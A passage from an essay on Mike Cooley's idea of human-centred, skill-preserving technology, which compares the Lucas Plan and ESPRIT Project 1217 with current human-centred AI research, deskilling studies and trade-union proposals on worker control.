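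Clearer evidence that AI can harm learning comes from a school. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which secondary school students learned a new mathematical concept. Some had no AI, some had a tool that solved the practice problems for them, and some had an AI tutor that probed what they knew and helped them fill the gaps. Students with the problem-solving tool did better than those without AI on the practice problems, but worse on a later test taken without AI. Students with the tutor did no worse on that test than those without AI.

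The students with the answer-giving tool had never had the skill, so they could not have lost it. Doug Belshaw, who writes about education and technology, discusses this as "never-skilling" in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling* (2026). Cash and colleagues describe a similar result for knowledge. People who researched a topic with AI spent less time on it and learned less than people who used Google, and later gave a friend shorter and less helpful advice. Cash and colleagues think the damage may be limited to the skills people hand over to AI, and that basic abilities such as working memory are probably more resilient.

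Students are not workers, but beginners at work also learn by doing tasks that a more experienced person could do faster. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, says senior programmers often work faster and better with AI, while juniors lose the chance to learn by working with their senior colleagues. The turners and architects in Cooley's article already had their skills, but the Combine had complained that Lucas was taking on too few apprentices. A firm that lets AI do its beginners' work could end up with the same shortage of skilled people.

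### Losing control of the job

None of these studies tests the central part of Cooley's argument. The Polish and Norwegian doctors still examined their patients themselves, and their clinics had not moved decisions to a planning office or replaced the doctors with less-trained staff. To test Cooley's claim, a researcher would have to follow a workplace as it adopted AI and record who decided what to do, how closely the system prescribed the steps and their timing, and how training and pay changed. Lundgren's survey did part of this for machine tools.

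The evidence on AI and control is mostly history and testimony. In *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, published in New Labor Forum, Resnikoff argues that employers have long used machinery to break up craft work into semi-skilled jobs and are now doing the same with AI. He adds that they use the technology to hide human labour so that they can pay less for it. Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. These interviews are good evidence that disruption happens and of how it feels, but they can't show how common it is because they exclude workers whose jobs AI hasn't disrupted.

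Communications of the ACM suggests that people with little training can use AI to do skilled work and so drive down wages, though it gives no wage figures. This is close to Rosenbrock's old warning, but the article mentions neither him nor Cooley. If it is right, the untrained people who get the jobs may be glad to have them. Cooley wanted people without degrees to help decide what to build, so he could hardly object to opening up skilled work. He would have asked whether the newcomers were learning to make decisions or only carrying out decisions made by the machine.

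Doctorow's argument about overseers depends on AI making errors that a person has to catch, so it will weaken as the systems improve and make fewer errors. That wouldn't help these workers much, since an employer who no longer needs someone to catch errors may no longer need the overseers. Doctorow's remedy is bargaining. He says the only thing that has ever stopped AI in the creative industries was the legal right of film studio employees to negotiate collectively over its use. If he is right, how much control workers lose depends partly on how well they are organised.

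### Do new machines create new skills?

New technology also creates skills, and AI may be doing so too. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, argue that a new "orchestration expertise" is emerging. People with it guide AI systems, judge the results and take responsibility for work they may not have been able to do themselves. One of the two writers watched his eight-year-old daughter make a song in an afternoon, using ChatGPT for the words and another program, Suno, for the music. They say she learned to direct the tools and to notice when the lyrics missed what she meant, though she did not learn to compose.

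Rousse and Scapini treat architecture's move from paper to computer-aided design as an ordinary case of a profession adapting to new tools, whereas Cooley saw it turning architects into bees. Neither they nor Cooley measured what architects could do before and after the change. Rousse and Scapini's argument about AI rests on philosophy and individual cases, and Scapini works for an AI company. But they raise the main difficulty themselves, which is that AI may be eliminating the junior jobs in which people have usually acquired the judgement needed to supervise it. They propose apprenticeships in which beginners use AI under the guidance of an experienced person.

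Newport's supervisor of messy agents and Rousse and Scapini's orchestrator have much the same job. Whether it is a good one depends on how the employer organises it. A programmer who decides what to build, has time to read the AI's output and can reject it is doing the planning that Taylor wanted to take away from workers. If the employer sets the targets and the pace, and the programmer just approves one piece of code after another, the job is much closer to what Cooley feared. Similarly, Belshaw thinks that some skills are not worth keeping, and that what matters is who decides which ones.

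Cooley would have accepted much of this, since he believed that engineers could design computers to support skill instead of replacing it. Beane likewise wants organisations to design AI around developing skills from the start. The mathematics study shows that design can matter, because the tutor did not do the harm that the answer-giving tool did. But a school has a reason to choose the tutor, since it exists to teach. An employer mainly wants the work done, and may prefer the tool that gives the answer.

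## What does "human-centred AI" owe to Cooley?

Cooley believed that engineers could build computers around the skill of the people who used them, and he and his allies called such systems human-centred. A large research field is now called human-centred AI. Researchers define it differently, but most want AI that strengthens people's abilities and stays under their control. Cooley has a documented link to the discussion of AI, mainly through an academic journal he helped to found, but leading accounts of the field's origins credit other people.

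### Two ways to program a lathe

In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley used the lathe to explain the idea. With a numerically controlled lathe, the programmer in the office decides how to machine a part, names its points, lines and surfaces, and builds each movement of the cutting tool from a limited set of commands. This leaves the turner on the shop floor with little to decide.

In the alternative system, the turner decides how to make the part. A screen shows the metal, the clamps that hold it and the position of the cutting tool. The turner moves the tool with a crank or joystick to cut the part on the screen, and the computer uses those movements to control the real lathe. The turner needs to know how to turn metal but doesn't need to know a programming language. Cooley called this "part programming by doing".

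Both methods automate the cutting, but they use different people's decisions. Cooley took the technique from David Gossard, who wrote his 1975 doctoral thesis on it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cooley complained that large companies and funding bodies had shown no enthusiasm for it, and thought their reasons were political. He gave no figures for speed, accuracy or cost, so he did not rule out commercial reasons. For example, an office programmer can prepare the next job while the lathe is still cutting the last one, and some curves are easier to describe in equations than to trace by hand.

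### Rosenbrock and the European project

Howard Rosenbrock, the control engineer who had warned about reducing design to simple choices, built an alternative at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology. His program drew displays of how stable a control system would be, how fast it would respond and how badly disturbances would affect it. A designer who was not satisfied could use the displays to find ways to improve the system. Rosenbrock thought programs that merely automated the design manual showed "a loss of belief in human abilities". In 1981 he wrote a paper about a manufacturing system "in which operators are not subordinate to machines".

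The European Community then spent £3.8 million over three years on a larger attempt, ESPRIT Project 1217. Nine partners in three countries tried to connect design, planning and machining in one computer system. Danish teams worked on design, German teams on planning and British teams on machining. Cooley's employer, the Greater London Enterprise Board, coordinated the work. Cooley wanted the system to treat workers' subjective judgements as valid scientific knowledge.

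The partners built a prototype from personal computers on a factory network, using existing software wherever they could. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, they demonstrated a group of lathes at Rolls-Royce's Leavesden plant and a small production unit for electrical connectors at a factory near Portsmouth. At the University of Bremen they showed scheduling software and a sketching program that let people draw a part by hand, discuss the drawing and then send it to the design computer.

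The demonstrations showed that the approach could work in a factory. Six of the partners expected to sell products based on it in 1990, but CORDIS lists no later sales and gives no measurements of output or skill. It notes that firms installing such a system for the first time would need significant changes in their organisation, culture, training and finances. Few firms would make those changes just to get a different lathe controller.

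The European Commission later funded research into what it called "anthropocentric production". Lehner's *Anthropocentric production systems* summarised an international project on the subject and emphasised making customised, high-quality goods and avoiding waste. These are reasons for an employer to value skilled workers, but they are quite different from Cooley's hope that the worker would "dominate the machine".

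### The journal *AI & Society*

Cooley's clearest link to AI is the journal *AI & Society*. Its founder, Karamjit Gill, describes its origins in *Architect or Bee? Mike Cooley* (2016). Gill worked with Cooley at the Enterprise Board in 1985–86, and Cooley sponsored a research trip on which Gill met American computer scientists. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, supported the idea of a European journal. Gill had planned to call it *Knowledge and Society*, but the publisher proposed the current title. Cooley was the founding chairman of its board until 2016. Gill dates the launch to July 1986, but a 1989 chapter by Cooley dates the first issue to July 1987. Cooley's article about the lathe appeared in the first volume.

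By then Cooley was applying the same approach to expert systems, the AI programs of the day, which drew conclusions from rules written by people. The Enterprise Board was developing one to bring specialist medical knowledge to family doctors. It was meant to display its assumptions and show doctor and patient a range of treatments instead of a single best one, so that they would have to discuss the choice. This is the most direct evidence that Cooley's human-centred systems included AI.

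Gill describes Cooley's ideal as a "human–machine symbiosis", in which people contribute judgement and machines contribute calculation. Gill kept using the idea in his own work, and Syracuse University lists a 2019 chapter by him called *Designing AI futures: A symbiotic vision*. He also says the Lucas Plan was a catalyst for the German movement to humanise work. This seems to overstate the Plan's influence, since West Germany began its programme on humanising work in 1974, before the Plan came out.

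After Cooley's death in 2020, Lowry (2020) posted a tribute that listed human-centred systems and socially useful production among the ideas he was known for. Lowry and Gill both admired Cooley. Their accounts are good evidence of his reputation, and Gill's is also good evidence of his part in the journal, but neither shows that the people who design AI today learned from him.

### Whom the field credits

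*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026), the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, gives a different history. In this account, engineers in the 1980s designed computers mainly for experts, and Donald Norman and others responded with human-centred design. Xu then applied the principle to AI in 2019, as did Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, in 2020. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) credits the same two men with the first systematic frameworks. Neither account of the field's origins mentions Cooley. Xu was writing partly about his own work, so his history may be selective, but he had no obvious reason to hide a debt to Cooley.

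Cooley is also missing from the references in the July 2025 version of *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025). This is more surprising, because Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, judges AI partly by whether it deskills people. For Guest, a calculator harms a child who has not yet learned to add, because the child can use it to avoid learning, but it does not harm an adult who can already add. Cooley also cared about the relationship between a machine and its user, but this similarity is not evidence that he influenced Guest.

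Shneiderman's book *Human-Centered AI* is the most important case. The University of Maryland's list of its contents includes chapters on governing AI through software engineering, business management, independent oversight and government regulation, and no chapter title mentions workers or unions. The list doesn't show whether he cites Cooley, but he did not make organised workers one of his main forms of governance.

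Human-centred AI shares a vocabulary with Cooley, but there is little evidence that it took its ideas from him. Some of his ideas may have reached the field without being cited, through researchers who read *AI & Society*. But Norman was writing at the same time as Cooley about a problem that many people had noticed, so the two traditions could easily have developed separately.

### Who decides, and what happens to skill

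The two traditions differ most over who decides what a system is for. The Lucas workers wanted a say in what their factory made. Proponents of human-centred AI ask how a system can serve people, but generally leave the employer or developer to decide whether to build it. Cooley's own tradition had moved in the same direction by the time of the European project. The new lathes at Leavesden changed how the operators worked, but Rolls-Royce still decided what they would make.

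Both traditions consult users about the design. In *The Social Shaping of Technology and Work*, Rauner, Rasmussen and Corbett (1988) set out the theory behind the European project and insisted that the people a system affects must help to define "human centred". They also saw that consulting users wouldn't be enough, because workers have conflicting interests. By contrast, *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) collected 81 published definitions and reduced them to 26 attributes, which 120 AI professionals and other experts were asked to check. That is a reasonable way to find out what a profession means by a term, but it wouldn't show an employer what a warehouse worker wants.

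Shneiderman's main contribution on control is to treat human control and machine autonomy as separate scales. A system can rank high on both, as when a camera focuses by itself while the photographer chooses every picture. This improves on the assumption that people lose control whenever a machine does more. But an employee who can easily override a program may still be unable to refuse it, even if they never wanted it. Rauner and his colleagues went further, saying that society should abandon technology it cannot control, though this did not give the workers in a particular plant a veto either.

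The European team also made skill a goal in its own right. They measured how humane a job was by how much the worker could learn while doing it, and warned that people lose motivation if they can't use what they have learned. They said human-centredness was not "'user friendly' writ large". A program that needs only one click is easy to use, but people learn little from it. Xu wants AI to enhance human performance and treats skill as something to protect, listing its erosion as a risk. But a system could still meet his aim by helping people produce more without teaching them anything.

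### What unions ask for now

A recent Welsh proposal comes close to Cooley on several of these points. *Worker-centred technology*, which Philippa Collins and Sandy Gould wrote for TUC Cymru, the Welsh part of the Trades Union Congress, appeared on 18 November 2026. More than 20 union representatives and officials spent a day using file cards to describe the technology in their workplaces and its benefits and problems, and then discussed what they would prefer. They wanted systems that workers could trust and that maintained and developed their skills, along with human oversight, safeguards and a share in governing the technology.

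Collins and Gould present worker-centred design as a form of user-centred design, and their summary and introduction mention neither Cooley nor the Lucas Plan. The file cards resemble the Combine's questionnaire, but the Combine also asked what the factory should make, while the Welsh participants were discussing the tools they used at work.

The proposal treats skill as a goal, as Cooley did, but is vague about whether workers could refuse a technology. Collins and Gould suggest trying out technologies in a "receptive" sector, with employers and the Welsh Government as partners, but an unreceptive employer could stay out. Nation.Cymru reported that the TUC has also called for a legal duty on employers to consult unions, but an employer can consult people and then ignore them. The workers in an earlier Welsh study, which Williams describes in *A snapshot of workers in Wales' understanding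 and experience of AI*, were already frustrated at how little they could negotiate over technology. Shared governance would give workers more than consultation only if they could stop or change a system.

The Communication Workers Union (CWU) has involved people who make AI as well as people who use it. It launched an inquiry into generative AI at the 2026 Labour Party conference, drawing on members who build, manage and evaluate these systems. According to the announcement in CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026), the inquiry expands on a motion that the TUC's congress had passed unanimously, calling for worker voice "for the benefit of workers and society". The Combine similarly connected workers' interests with the public's, but the announcement does not mention the Combine or Cooley.

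### Calculation and judgement

Cooley described people as slow, inconsistent and unreliable but highly creative, and computers as fast, consistent and reliable but "totally non-creative". Rosenbrock thought the mind was better than computers at recognising patterns, assessing complicated situations and making the intuitive leap to a new solution. Both concluded that computers should do the calculation and people should make the judgements.

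This seems to conflict with Cooley's other claim, that dividing design into creative and uncreative parts is Taylorist. The two are compatible if the designer decides from moment to moment what to hand over to the computer. Designers could do that with Rosenbrock's displays, but not with a program that took them through a fixed series of choices.

The claim about what machines can't do has not held up well. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, published in 2026, the less experienced doctors found more growths when AI software marked suspicious spots for them. Spotting growths is pattern recognition, which Rosenbrock had assigned to humans. This is a modest example because the doctors still carried out the examinations. But AI now writes software and proves new mathematical theorems, which is hard to describe as calculation without judgement.

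Cooley wrote that tacit knowledge and intuition "cannot or should not" be reduced to rules. He was thinking of expert systems, which needed somebody to write the rules down. Modern AI learns largely from examples, so a worker no longer has to explain a skill before a machine can acquire some of it. The Lucas worker who said how thick an axle should be could not explain his answer, but a program trained on enough successful and broken axles might give the same one. It may still be true that such skill cannot be reduced to written rules, but this no longer shows that employers need the worker who has it.

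Xu's case for human authority has a similar weakness. He argues that people should make final decisions partly because AI won't be able to handle many complex situations alone in the foreseeable future. That reason will no longer hold if AI learns to handle them.

"Should not" is a claim about values, so better machines don't refute it. People may want work in which they learn and use their abilities, even if a computer could do it for them. But keeping that work for people has a drawback when the computer does it better. A patient would reasonably prefer the examination that finds more growths, whatever its effect on the doctor's skills. The Combine had asked its members to think as consumers as well as producers, so Cooley could not have ignored the patient. His complaint about the pace of work also applies to machines that perform well, because the faster a system produces good answers,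 the harder it is for the person who has to approve them to keep up.

The argument for democratic control holds up best. The medical program at the Enterprise Board offered several treatments because patients might want different things. A patient weighing a longer life against unpleasant side effects is deciding what they want, not trying to predict more accurately than the computer. Workers and neighbours are making the same kind of decision when they choose whether a factory should make weapons or heat pumps. Even if a machine gave them excellent advice, its owner would not gain the right to decide for them.

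The Lucas workers could bargain because the company needed their knowledge. If AI can supply that knowledge, workers will have as strong a moral claim to control as before, but less power to make an employer respect it.
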